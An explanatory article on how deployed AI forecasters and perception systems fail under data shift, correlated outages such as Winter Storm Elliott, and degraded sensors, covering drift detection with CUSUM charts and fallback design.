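Engineers often monitor a deployed model by measuring how far new data differ from old data. One common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which pairs the readings from two periods in order of size and averages the gaps between the pairs. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether such measures predict less accurate forecasts. They ran Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without retraining, on nine shifts in Californian road traffic, such as from weekdays to weekends or from peak to off-peak hours. In seven of the nine, the models did as well as before or better. In San Diego, the smallest shift, from weekdays to weekends, increased error the most, by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM.

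The reason lies in how these models prepare their inputs. The software subtracts the mean m of the recent history x, divides by its standard deviation s, makes a forecast g on this standard scale and then reverses the conversion:

f(x) = s · g((x − m)/s) + m

If every reading is multiplied by a positive number a and then raised by b, the mean becomes am + b and the standard deviation becomes as. The standardised history is the same as before, so g gives the same result, and

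f(ax + b) = a · f(x) + b.

Suppose all readings, in both the history and the forecast period, are 1,000 higher than usual. The forecast is then 1,000 higher too, and its error does not change, although the Wasserstein distance from the usual readings is 1,000.

This protection applies only after the surge has entered the history. At the onset, the history still looks ordinary, so a forecast that would otherwise have been exactly right is too low by the full size of the surge. The heaters in Erbil caused this kind of error. Protection against a change of scale also limits only the relative error. If demand and its fluctuations double, the error in megawatts doubles too, without a matching increase in the operator's reserve.

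The largest shifts in the study were from peak to off-peak hours, when traffic is easier to predict. The results therefore show that statistical distance is a poor predictor of harm, but they don't show that surges are harmless.

Bishi and colleagues also tried to improve the forecasts for San Diego weekends. Adjusting Chronos-2 on each new stretch of traffic as it arrived raised the average error from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles per 15 minutes. Training on weekend data worked much better. A traffic network trained on a sample that included weekends had an error of 15.4, compared with 29.3 for the same network trained on an equally large sample of weekdays. Because weekends are known in advance, the researchers also tried a simple switch, using Chronos-2 on weekdays and a plain historical average at weekends, which reduced the weekend error to 21.6.

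### Benchmarks built on named scenarios

If neither average error nor statistical distance identifies the dangerous conditions, testers can specify those conditions and test for them directly. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) proposes building each test case by applying an explicit rule to an ordinary record so that it represents, say, a heat wave. The case would state the heat wave's size and duration, along with a difficulty score that rises with both. Testers could then plot a forecaster's error against severity to see where the forecaster starts to fail. The proposal covers four families of failure: a brief event in one series, a brief break in the relationship between several series, a lasting change of regime, and a failure that spreads from one part of a system to another.

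The paper argues for testing forecasters on invented scenarios. It says larger models may not solve the problem, even if their training data contains many past disasters, because the next disaster may not resemble them. It also argues that there are too few real events to test a forecaster at graded levels of severity, even if invented scenarios are less realistic. To keep developers from training their models to pass the published scenarios, the paper suggests keeping some combinations secret.

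The proposal also doesn't resolve how to set the correct answer in a test of a demand surge. A designer can simulate a faulty sensor by corrupting the input and keeping the true outcome, but simulating a surge also requires deciding how much people would have demanded, which nobody knows. A designer who used the Texas temperature curve for a 43°C afternoon would set the "correct" answer almost 10,000 MW above any load on record, and an accurate forecast could be marked wrong. The proposal includes no experiments, so it is unclear whether such benchmarks would rank forecasters differently from existing ones.

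### Which surges can be forecast?

The 2020 lockdowns show how a shock can change behaviour. They mostly reduced electricity demand, but they posed the same forecasting problem as an unprecedented surge. Offices stood empty on working days, so temperature and the day of the week no longer had their usual relationship to load. Zhao, Xu and Xue note that previously reliable models made errors several times their normal size.

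*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes two ways to adapt load forecasts. The first updates the model's coefficients with each new observation, so that the model gradually learns the new pattern. The second transfers what was learned from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier. Both methods reduced the errors, but only the second could help from the first day, because the first cannot work until the change begins to appear in the data.

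AI forecasters can predict electricity demand in a heat wave or cold snap about as far ahead as the weather can be forecast, provided the event is within the range of past ones. Demand changes steeply with temperature at the extremes, however, so errors in the weather forecast cause larger errors in the demand forecast. Forecasters can also predict surges that follow the calendar if the training data include similar days. For a festival, they can predict when the crowd will come because the date is public, but not how large it will be without records of a comparable festival. Similarly, when the temperature goes beyond anything on record, load will almost certainly be high, but forecasters can only extrapolate its exact level.

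When people change their behaviour without warning, even a good forecaster can do little except adjust quickly once the change shows up in the data. Where shortages have hidden past demand, a better model won't recover it from sales or load figures alone. The operator would need to record when shelves were empty or customers were cut off, so that a model can treat the figures for those hours as minimum demand.

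## Why do failures arrive together?

A cold snap that raises demand for electricity can also freeze the power plants needed to meet it. When failures arrive together, they usually have a common cause, such as a storm, a shared fuel supply or a faulty software release. Planners who treat such failures as independent can underestimate the chance of a large joint failure by a factor of a million.

### Twenty power units

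Suppose a grid has 20 power units, each unavailable on 5% of days. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly k units are out on a given day is C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from 20. Summing this from k = 10 to k = 20 gives the chance that at least half the units are out, about 1 in 88 million.

Now suppose a cold snap comes on 2% of days and stops each of the 20 units with probability one half. To keep each unit's overall failure rate at 5%, the rate on other days must be (0.05 − 0.02 × 0.5)/0.98, or about 4.1%. On a cold day, the chance of losing 10 or more units is the chance of at least 10 heads in 20 coin tosses, which is 58.8%. Other days add almost nothing, so the overall chance is 0.02 × 0.588, or about 1.2%.

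| | Independent failures | With cold snaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days on which a given unit is out | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of units out | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that 10 or more are out | 1 in 88 million | 1.2% |
| Spare units needed to cover 99% of days | 4 | 10 |

One unit's record isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies, at least if cold days come one at a time. Comparing pairs of units helps only a little. With cold snaps, the correlation between two units' outages is only 0.09, and if one unit is out, the chance that another is out rises from 5% to 13%. The danger is visible only on days when many units fail at once.

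Once the weather is known, the units in this example fail independently, at a rate of 4.1% on an ordinary day and 50% on a bitterly cold one. So a planner who hears on Monday that Friday will be bitterly cold should plan for ten lost units on Friday rather than one.

### Dependence in the tail

Power units are either on or off, but load, wind speed and delivery time vary continuously. For such quantities, statisticians measure joint extremes with the tail-dependence coefficient:

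λ = limit, as q approaches 1, of P(Y is above its q-quantile | X is above its q-quantile).

At q = 0.99, this is the chance that a day is among the worst 1% for Y, given that it is among the worst 1% for X. The coefficient λ is the value that chance approaches as q approaches 1. It is 0 for independent quantities and 1 for quantities that always rise and fall together.

The most familiar model of dependence, the Gaussian, sets λ to zero for any correlation ρ below 1. To see why, take two standard normal variables X and Y. If both exceed t, their sum exceeds 2t. The sum is normal with variance 2(1 + ρ), so

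P(X > t and Y > t) ≤ P(Z > ct), where c = √(2/(1 + ρ))

and Z is another standard normal variable. When ρ is below 1, c is above 1. A normal tail shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2), so dividing P(Z > ct) by P(X > t) leaves a factor of about e^(−(c² − 1)t²/2), which goes to zero as t grows. Far enough out, the two variables behave as if they had nothing to do with each other.

In a Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that Y is extreme given that X is extreme falls from 24% for the worst 5% of days to 13% for the worst 1% and 5.4% for the worst 0.1%. In a Student's t model with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, that chance levels off at about 25%. This is because the model multiplies both variables by the same random scale, which acts much like the cold snap in making both likely to be extreme on days when it is large.

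Giving each quantity its own heavy tail does not fix this. A Gaussian copula joins quantities with any distributions using the Gaussian pattern of dependence. Because λ depends only on ranks, it stays at zero in this model however heavy the separate tails are.

In practice, the limit matters less than the model's accuracy at the level where the operator runs out of capacity, and a Gaussian model can be wrong there too. A Gaussian model fitted to match each of the 20 units' outage rates and each pair's chance of being out together gives a chance of about 0.3% that 10 or more are out. That is far closer than 1 in 88 million, but still only a quarter of the true figure.

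### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States between 21 and 26 December 2022. The fullest account is *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

The National Weather Service warned of the cold on 14 December, and grid operators began issuing alerts days before it arrived. But the storm was about 2,000 miles wide and the temperature fell very fast. In Charleston, West Virginia, it dropped from 7°C to −16°C in six hours.

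The eight hardest-hit grid operators each forecast their peak demand for 23 and 24 December four times, from four days ahead to one day ahead. Of these 64 forecasts, 56 were too low. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December. Most of the operators' models used only three years of past loads, which contained few holiday weekends and little or no comparable cold. The models also predicted that the holiday would reduce demand, and it didn't. Some operators later reran their forecasts with the correct temperatures and still got the load wrong, so errors in the weather forecast were only part of the problem. Two operators had added a margin for forecast error, and they had the smallest errors on 24 December.

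Meanwhile, unplanned outages at power plants peaked at 90,500 MW, about 13% of the generation planners expected to have that winter. Plants already out of service brought the total to 127,000 MW. FERC and NERC attribute 31% of the individual failures to freezing, 24% to fuel and 41% to mechanical or electrical faults. Mechanical and electrical faults also became more common as the temperature fell, so they were not independent of the freezing failures. Over three quarters of the units that froze did so at temperatures above the limits their owners had documented.

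Many of the plants depended on the same gas supply. Wells froze, and icy roads kept repair crews away from them. Production in the Marcellus and Utica shale formations, which together supplied more gas than any other US region, fell by 23% and 54% respectively at the worst points. At the same time, home heating pushed the country's gas consumption to a record. Many gas-fired plants had no firm contract for gas or for pipeline space, so they were among the first to go without gas. In the area run by PJM, which serves 13 states between Illinois and the Atlantic, outages caused by fuel problems grew from about 600 MW at 6 a.m. on 23 December to 9,000 MW twelve hours later.

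PJM's winter plan allowed for 16,500 MW of generator outages, a further 6,200 MW from the largest single gas or electric failure, and 6,100 MW for a spell without wind or sun. On the morning of 24 December, about 57,000 MW was unavailable, roughly twice the planned total. Unplanned failures had taken out over 24% of PJM's fleet, while the 16,500 MW in the plan was about 9% of capacity. In the cold wave of January 2014, the share lost to unplanned failures had been 22%.

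Neighbouring operators usually help each other, and several had counted on imports in their winter plans. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) lost nearly 6,000 MW on the morning of 23 December and at first covered the gap with power from four neighbours. Then demand rose further, more plants failed and PJM had to halve its contribution. At 10:31 a.m., TVA ordered power cuts for the first time in its history. That afternoon, PJM withdrew 400 MW from the Kentucky utilities LG&E and KU. TVA supplied that power instead, but needed it back by 6 p.m., and the Kentucky utilities began cutting off customers too. By the next morning, operators across the Southeast were short of power at the same time. The cuts totalled more than 5,400 MW, the most operators had ever ordered on the eastern grid.

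Emergency measures also failed at the same time. PJM called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use in a crisis and estimated that this had saved 7,400 MW, but later found that the figure was about 3,500 MW. Perhaps many of these customers had already closed for the holiday weekend and had little left to switch off. PJM still avoided power cuts, partly by borrowing reserves from the Northeast. More than 150 of the units that operators rely on to restart the grid after a total blackout also had outages during the storm. Most of the lost capacity ran on gas.

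Grid operators plan for the loss of large single components, but Winter Storm Elliott disrupted 1,702 generating units, many of them more than once. FERC and NERC recommend that operators consider a wider range of outcomes several days ahead, including simultaneous problems in neighbouring grids.

### Later winters

The eastern grid has done better since Elliott. In January 2025, unplanned outages peaked at 71,022 MW across the eastern and Texas grids, according to NERC, and operators did not have to cut off any customers. The storms differed, so the comparison is rough, but the 2025 peak was lower even though it covers a larger area.

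Winter Storms Fern and Gianna followed in early 2026. FERC reports that generator outages were comparable to those of January 2025, that gas production declined only moderately, and that neither the electric nor the gas system had significant disruptions. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, credits better preparation and power transfers between regions. The sharp fall must be relative to storms before January 2025, since FERC found outages comparable to that month's.

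It is hard to say how much of this is due to sturdier plants. FERC also credits emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy, which made extra generation available, and it still lists load forecasting as an area for improvement. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, called Fern "a near-miss event", according to Power Magazine. The shared fuel supply also remains a weakness. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, November 2026) reports a NERC warning that pipeline and transmission limits could cause shortfalls in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England in extreme weather.

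### Shared models and shared suppliers

AI can add a common cause of failure when many operators rely on the same model. Suppose ten neighbouring grid operators each use their own forecasting model, and each model fails badly on 5% of days, independently of the others, leaving its operator short of power. The group can cope with up to three operators being short, because the other seven can help. Four or more are short on about 0.1% of days. Then all ten switch to a single model that fails on only 3% of days, but fails for everyone at once. Each operator has made a sensible choice, and its forecasts fail less often, but the group now runs short about 30 times as often.

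Whether switching to the shared model is a mistake depends on how the losses combine. If the operators were ten unconnected bakeries, the shared model would be better, because the average number of failures a day falls from 0.5 to 0.3. It may also learn from more storms than any one operator has seen. But the shared model becomes a problem when operators depend on each other's spare capacity, as they did during Elliott.

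Different models can make similar errors. The operators in Elliott's path ran their own forecasts, but most of the forecasts missed in the same direction. The operators faced the same weather and holiday, and they all lacked relevant history. Similarly, in Neupane's study of homes in Erbil, every model missed the week when households turned on their heaters.

Researchers have measured the problem most directly in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on two public leaderboards and in screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar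 errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. This suggests that buying the two best models may provide less of a safeguard than it seems, although exam questions are very different from load forecasts.

There is some evidence, though, that models trained on the same data can make different errors in extreme events, as the two networks that Abubakkar and colleagues averaged for the Texas grid evidently did. Operators can check this for their own models by comparing errors on the worst days only, since errors that are weakly correlated over the whole year may still be strongly correlated on those days.

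A cloud provider can be a common cause of failure, just as a gas pipeline can. If ten operators run different models in one data centre, a power failure there stops all ten. The models can also share a data source, such as a national weather service, and a gap or error in that data then affects every forecast.

A backup helps only if it doesn't depend on the thing that failed. During Winter Storm Elliott, pipeline facilities lost mains power 53 times, for about nine hours on average, but only one of these losses affected customers. The compressor stations that push gas along the pipes had backup equipment that ran on gas or portable generators. For an operator whose forecasts come from the cloud, the equivalent might be a simple model on a computer in the control room, with its own copy of recent data. It would be less accurate but would keep running if the cloud became unavailable.

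### A simulated pipeline with AI at every stage

Perrier simulates a logistics pipeline with forecasting, picking and delivery stages to show how dependence between AI failures might change a firm's losses. The pipeline is run without AI, with AI in picking only, and with AI at all three stages. One version of the simulation links the stages with a Gaussian copula. The other uses a Markov chain, in which the system moves at random between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, with probabilities that depend on the current state.

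| | Average loss | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copula, no AI | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula, AI in picking only | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula, AI at all stages | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain, AI in picking only | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain, AI at all stages | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

In the copula version, using AI throughout lowers VaR by 29% but raises CVaR by 25%. In the Markov version, AI makes every measure worse, even the average. Perrier takes this to show that correlated AI failures across several stages can amplify overall risk.

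The numbers mean little, because Perrier assumed both the failure rates and the links between stages. In the copula version, joint failures probably explain little of the rise in CVaR, because a Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. The rise more likely comes from single stages with heavy tails, especially picking, where 2% of the AI's times come from a Pareto distribution. The forecasting stage can hardly be the cause, because its supposedly extreme errors average 3.7%, while its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10%.

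The total is also odd, because it adds a percentage forecast error to two lengths of time. A negative forecast error therefore cancels out a delay, although forecasting too little or too much can slow down a real warehouse. To use the method, a firm would first have to convert all three stages into money or hours.

### How few joint failures there are to learn from

Joint extremes are scarce even in long records, which makes it hard to replace assumptions with data. Ten years of daily data contain only three or four days in the worst 0.1% for any one quantity. If a second quantity has a 5.4% chance of being equally extreme on those days, as in the Gaussian example, the expected number of joint days is 0.2. If the chance is really 25%, the expected number is 0.9, and the probability of seeing none is still 40%, even if the days are independent. A record without a joint failure is therefore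 consistent with both models, although joint failures are nearly five times as likely under one as under the other.

Pooling data from several storms has limited value because the storms are not draws from one distribution. FERC and NERC count five cold-weather events in 11 years in which plant failures endangered the grid, with outages ranging from 15,800 MW in 2018 to 90,500 MW during Winter Storm Elliott. These events struck different regions, and owners changed their plants between events.

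Distant operators still had power to spare in the 2018 and 2021 events, but in Elliott most of the neighbours ran short together. A planner who had seen only the first two events might have concluded that imports would be available in the next storm. With one shared shortage in three storms, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such shortages runs from about 1% to 91%.

Planners can learn more from the record by modelling the cause of failures, for example by estimating how the failure rate of gas plants rises as the temperature falls. Moderately cold days are common enough to provide data for this, but planners then have to extrapolate to severe cold, and failures depend on more than temperature. The coldest areas were further below their normal lows in the 2021 storm than in Elliott, yet Elliott caused more outages. It covered more of the country and generally brought stronger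 winds, which cool equipment faster.

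## What happens when sensors degrade, and can the system tell?

Ice that shuts down a gas plant can also disable a thermometer. Software can easily detect a missing reading, but a false reading within the ordinary range is much harder to detect, and usually impossible to detect from that sensor alone.

### Noise, drift, dropout and plausible errors

Suppose a grid operator uses the Texas temperature curve to forecast load from a single thermometer. The true temperature is −10°C, at which the curve gives about 71,600 MW.

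Noise is random scatter around the true value. If a reading is typically off by 1°C, the forecast is off by about 2,500 MW in either direction. Averaging 25 independent readings cuts the typical error to a fifth. Noise therefore does the most harm when there is no time to average, or when scatter around a threshold keeps switching equipment on and off.

Drift is an error that grows slowly in one direction, often because an instrument is ageing. A thermometer that gains 0.1°C a month reads 1.2°C too warm after a year, which makes the forecast about 2,900 MW too low. Averaging its readings doesn't help, because they all share the error. Regular retraining can hide the problem, since the model learns to associate the drifted readings with the right load. When a technician then replaces the thermometer, the forecasts immediately become too high.

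With dropout, the readings stop, and the harm depends on what the software uses in their place. Many systems repeat the last value, which is sensible for a gap of a few minutes. But if a thermometer in Charleston had failed just before Winter Storm Elliott arrived, its last value would have been 23°C too high six hours later.

Filling the gap this way replaces a missing reading with one that is wrong but plausible. This is the most dangerous kind of bad reading because nothing prompts anyone to look for the error, so it can be large and last a long time. For example, a thermometer buried in snow might report a steady −2°C. No range check would reject that value, and the forecast would be about 17,000 MW too low. Each value in the suspicious temperature data from Neupane's study of homes in Erbil was also believable on its own.

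A camera error can look plausible because it makes the road appear empty. Detection software produces a list of objects, so if glare hides the only car ahead, the list is the same as on a clear road with no car.

### Why a second sensor may not help

Suppose a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, are each unusable 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are out 0.01% of the time. But if half of each sensor's bad time comes from thick fog that disables both, they are out together about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Adding a second camera would hardly help, because the fog would disable it too.

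Voting among sensors can make things worse. If ice stops two of three thermometers at the same reading, a controller that follows the majority will discard the reading from the one that still works.

Sensors that rely on different physics share fewer weaknesses. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, includes radar because fog degrades cameras most, weakens lidar and leaves radar largely unaffected. However, radar gives a much sparser picture, and a power failure in the car would stop all three sensors.

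### Accuracy in rain, fog and snow

Researchers often test perception with 3D object detection, in which software has to place a box around each car, pedestrian or other object near the vehicle. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100. It is high if the software finds most objects, places the boxes accurately and reports few objects that aren't there.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) simulated sensor degradation in data recorded on drives in Boston and Singapore. They blurred parts of the camera images in the pattern of real dirt on lenses and randomly deleted 90% of the lidar points. The detector, BEVFusion, was trained only on clean data.

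| Sensors and simulated damage | Clean mAP | Degraded mAP | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera alone, soiled lens | 35.6 | 20.9 | −41% |
| Lidar alone, 90% of points lost | 64.7 | 34.1 | −47% |
| Both, soiled lens | 68.5 | 65.7 | −4% |
| Both, 90% of lidar points lost | 68.5 | 50.1 | −27% |

Adding cameras to the lidar raises the score by less than 4 points in clean conditions, but by 16 points when the lidar has lost 90% of its point cloud.

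Kumar and colleagues damaged only one sensor at a time, but a real storm might damage both at once. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports tests of the same detector with heavy simulated corruption of both sensors. The table shows how many points the detector lost from its score of 68.5 on clean data.

| Simulated corruption | Lidar only | Camera only | Sum of the two | Both at once |
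| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

Corrupting both sensors lowered performance by more than the two separate losses added together, because neither sensor could make up for the other. Adding up single-sensor test results would therefore understate the danger. The paper's own network, designed to cope with corrupted inputs, reduced the joint loss to 5.6 points in fog but only to 11.1 in snow.

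A sensor that has almost failed can also be worse than no sensor. BEVFusion scored 11.3 with clean cameras but only one of the lidar's 32 laser beams working, while the camera-only version that Kumar and colleagues tested scored 35.6. The combined network had presumably learned to depend on the lidar and had no way of learning when to stop depending on it.

A similar problem appears in real weather. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used drives recorded in rain, fog, sleet and snow, and sorted them by how much of the camera image was obscured. They added a camera to each of two detectors that combine lidar with radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF. The scores are for detecting ordinary cars, so they are not comparable with those above.

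| Detector and inputs | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera weighted by reliability | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera weighted by reliability | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

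The camera helped in clear conditions, but when snow, rain or fog covered the whole image it made both detectors worse, and 3D-LRF lost a third of its remaining accuracy. To fix this, Park and colleagues trained a small network to estimate how reliable each part of the image is. During training, they compared what the camera picked up at each spot with what the lidar and radar picked up there, using drives they had labelled as clear or fully obscured. The detector then gives less weight to the unreliable parts, which removed nearly all of the harm. However, when the network had to learn the weights from detection errors alone, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. A detector therefore doesn't automatically learn to recognise bad input, and its developers had to train it to do so.

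The rows of this table are easier to compare than the columns, because the clear and obscured drives also differed in roads and traffic. In the same data, L4DR with lidar and radar scored 89.7 in fog and 76.8 in normal weather, and the fog surely didn't cause the higher score. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) likewise found that detection can improve with heavier snowfall in real recordings, and attributes this to other factors that vary with the snow. Simulations avoid this problem by using the same scenes in every condition, but they only approximate the weather. Real fog, for example, removes lidar points unevenly and can create false ones.

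Some of the performance loss comes from unfamiliar data rather than missing information. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) found that lidar detectors trained only on clear weather did very poorly on real Canadian snow data, and that adding some of that data to their training set helped greatly. Exposure to snow may not explain the whole improvement, because the added data also came from the same vehicle and roads as the test data.

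### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can detect when its sensors are failing. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software that is supposed to detect when poor visibility is degrading the cameras and warn the driver.

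NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it closed the evaluation and moved to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in the crashes it reviewed failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

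Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated software, and its engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been others.

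In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked Tesla how long the software takes to recognise that its view is obstructed, to alert the driver and to disengage. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether changes meant to reduce false detections had caused the software to miss more real ones. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. As of early December, NHTSA had not closed the investigation or announced a recall.

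People also crash in fog without FSD, and NHTSA has published no crash rate for these conditions, so nine crashes do not show that FSD is more dangerous in fog than an unassisted driver. The evidence about warnings is stronger. The driver is the fallback for this system and can't do much if the first warning comes just before impact. Tesla's publicity may also make drivers less ready to take over. The letter cites a company post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

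### Detecting a shift with a cumulative-sum chart

A simple timer will catch dropout, and a rise in scatter will reveal noise. For drift and other lasting shifts, engineers often use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations until they become too large to be chance. It needs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the readings from a period when the sensor was working properly. For each new reading x, the software calculates

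z = (x − μ)/σ

and updates two running sums, which both start at zero:

U = max(0, previous U + z − k)

D = max(0, previous D − z − k)

It raises an alarm when U or D exceeds h. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary scatter from accumulating. The sums never fall below zero, so a long good record can't delay an alarm.

Suppose k = 0.5 and h = 5, and a sensor starts to read about one standard deviation too high. The next ten values of z are 1.2, 0.3, 1.9, 0.6, 1.5, −0.2, 1.8, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.4. U then takes the values 0.7, 0.5, 1.9, 2.0, 3.0, 2.3, 3.6, 4.2, 4.4 and 5.3. The alarm comes at the tenth reading, although no single reading was unusual.

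On average, the chart also takes about ten readings to catch a shift of this size. When nothing is wrong, it gives a false alarm about every 465 readings. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean gives a false alarm every 370 readings and takes 44 to catch the same shift.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. With k = 0.5, and if readings are independent and normally distributed, the averages are roughly

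readings between false alarms ≈ e^(h + 1.17)

readings needed to catch a shift of one standard deviation ≈ 2(h + 0.17).

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it, so raising h can greatly reduce false alarms while adding a fairly modest delay. How much delay is acceptable depends on how quickly harm follows. For hourly readings from a slowly drifting thermometer, the chart would take ten hours to raise an alarm and give a false one about every 19 days, which is probably fine.

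A car that takes ten readings a second would get its alarm after one second, after travelling 30 metres at motorway speed. It would also get a false alarm every 47 seconds. To reduce false alarms to one in 1,000 hours of driving, the alarm threshold h has to rise to about 16.2. Detection then takes 3.3 seconds, or nearly 100 metres. The detector would probably do worse in practice, because successive camera images are not independent.

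Larger shifts are quicker to catch, but even a shift of three standard deviations takes between two and three readings on average to detect, which can be too slow. During Winter Storm Elliott, a chart of daily load-forecast errors would have taken two or three days to detect a shift of that size, but the Tennessee Valley Authority was cutting off customers on the first morning.

If a degraded sensor can cause harm before the chart has enough readings to detect the problem, the chart only helps to explain the accident afterwards. Taking readings more often helps if each one adds new information. Watching for the cause of the degradation may work better, because a forecast of freezing fog arrives hours before the fog. Otherwise the system needs enough margin to stay safe until the chart detects the problem, such as a longer distance to the car in front.

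A chart of a sensor's own readings also misses errors that look normal. Engineers can look for these by charting the difference between the sensor's readings and those from an independent source, such as a neighbouring weather station. The thermometer buried in snow would then stand out, unless the neighbouring one were buried too. Engineers also need a fixed reference to detect slow drift, because software that keeps recalculating μ from recent readings will treat the drift as normal.

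### From an alarm to a decision

An alarm is useful only if somebody has already decided how to respond to it. Dai and colleagues propose a loop of signal, trigger, action and authority. The signals are measurements such as the remaining safety margin, the output of a detection chart or the rate of near misses. The triggers are thresholds set in advance. When a signal crosses a hard threshold, the system limits the actions it may take. If the problem persists, it switches to a conservative policy, and if high risk continues, a human must approve each action before the system commits to it. The system logs each step and the reasons for it.

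For software that orders warehouse stock, the signal could be the gap between recorded stock and what workers count on the shelves. When the CUSUM chart of that gap crosses its threshold h, the software is limited to ordering twice the usual amount. If the gap persists, the software switches to a simple rule that tops up stock to a fixed level, which Dai and colleagues suggest as a fallback because it is easy to understand. If that doesn't help, a manager approves every order.

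However, if the simple rule uses the same faulty records, it will order the wrong amount too. A better fallback would be to order last month's average amount until someone counts the stock.

Dai and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers, but give no figures. An operator checking 200 sensors hourly, each on a chart with h = 5, would get about ten false alarms a day. If one sensor fails each month, staff would see about 300 false alarms for every real one, and would probably start to ignore alarms. Real alarms can also arrive at once, as when a blackout in San Francisco led to more requests from Waymo's cars than its staff could handle.

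False alarms do less harm when the first response is mild. On the day of its letter to Tesla, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This suggests that some unnecessary slowing may be acceptable in order to catch more real failures, at least if it is gentle and infrequent.

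The sequence of steps should also depend on how much time there is to respond. A warehouse manager can review an order the next morning, so it makes sense for human approval to be the last and most restrictive step. On a motorway there may be no time for approval, so the car has to slow down while it alerts the driver.

### Is stopping always the safe choice?

When its data may be unreliable, a warehouse robot or a delivery van in a car park should often stop, because it is safe when stationary. Many other systems have no safe stopped state. Cutting off customers is the harm that a grid operator is trying to avoid, and a hospital can't stop admitting emergency patients because its demand forecast has failed.

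Stopping can also be deadly for a car. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 was stopped in a live lane of a Florida highway before a fatal crash, and that Tesla's data showed its driver assistance was engaged. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two such cases. Police could not say why the car in Florida had stopped, so the crash is evidence that a stationary car is dangerous, but not that a fallback was faulty. Fog increases the danger because drivers approaching from behind can't see well either.

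A car can instead reduce its speed to match how far its sensors can still detect an obstacle. If that distance is d metres, the car takes half a second to react and it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the highest speed v at which it can stop in time satisfies

0.5v + v²/12 = d.

When d is 60 metres, v is 24 metres per second, or 86 km/h. At 20 metres, it is about 46 km/h. If that is still too fast for the conditions, or too slow for the traffic behind, the car should leave the road at the next exit or pull onto the shoulder while it can still detect the shoulder. All of this depends on estimating d correctly. Software that mistakes fog for an empty road will overestimate d and won't slow down.

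## How does local congestion become a system-wide failure?

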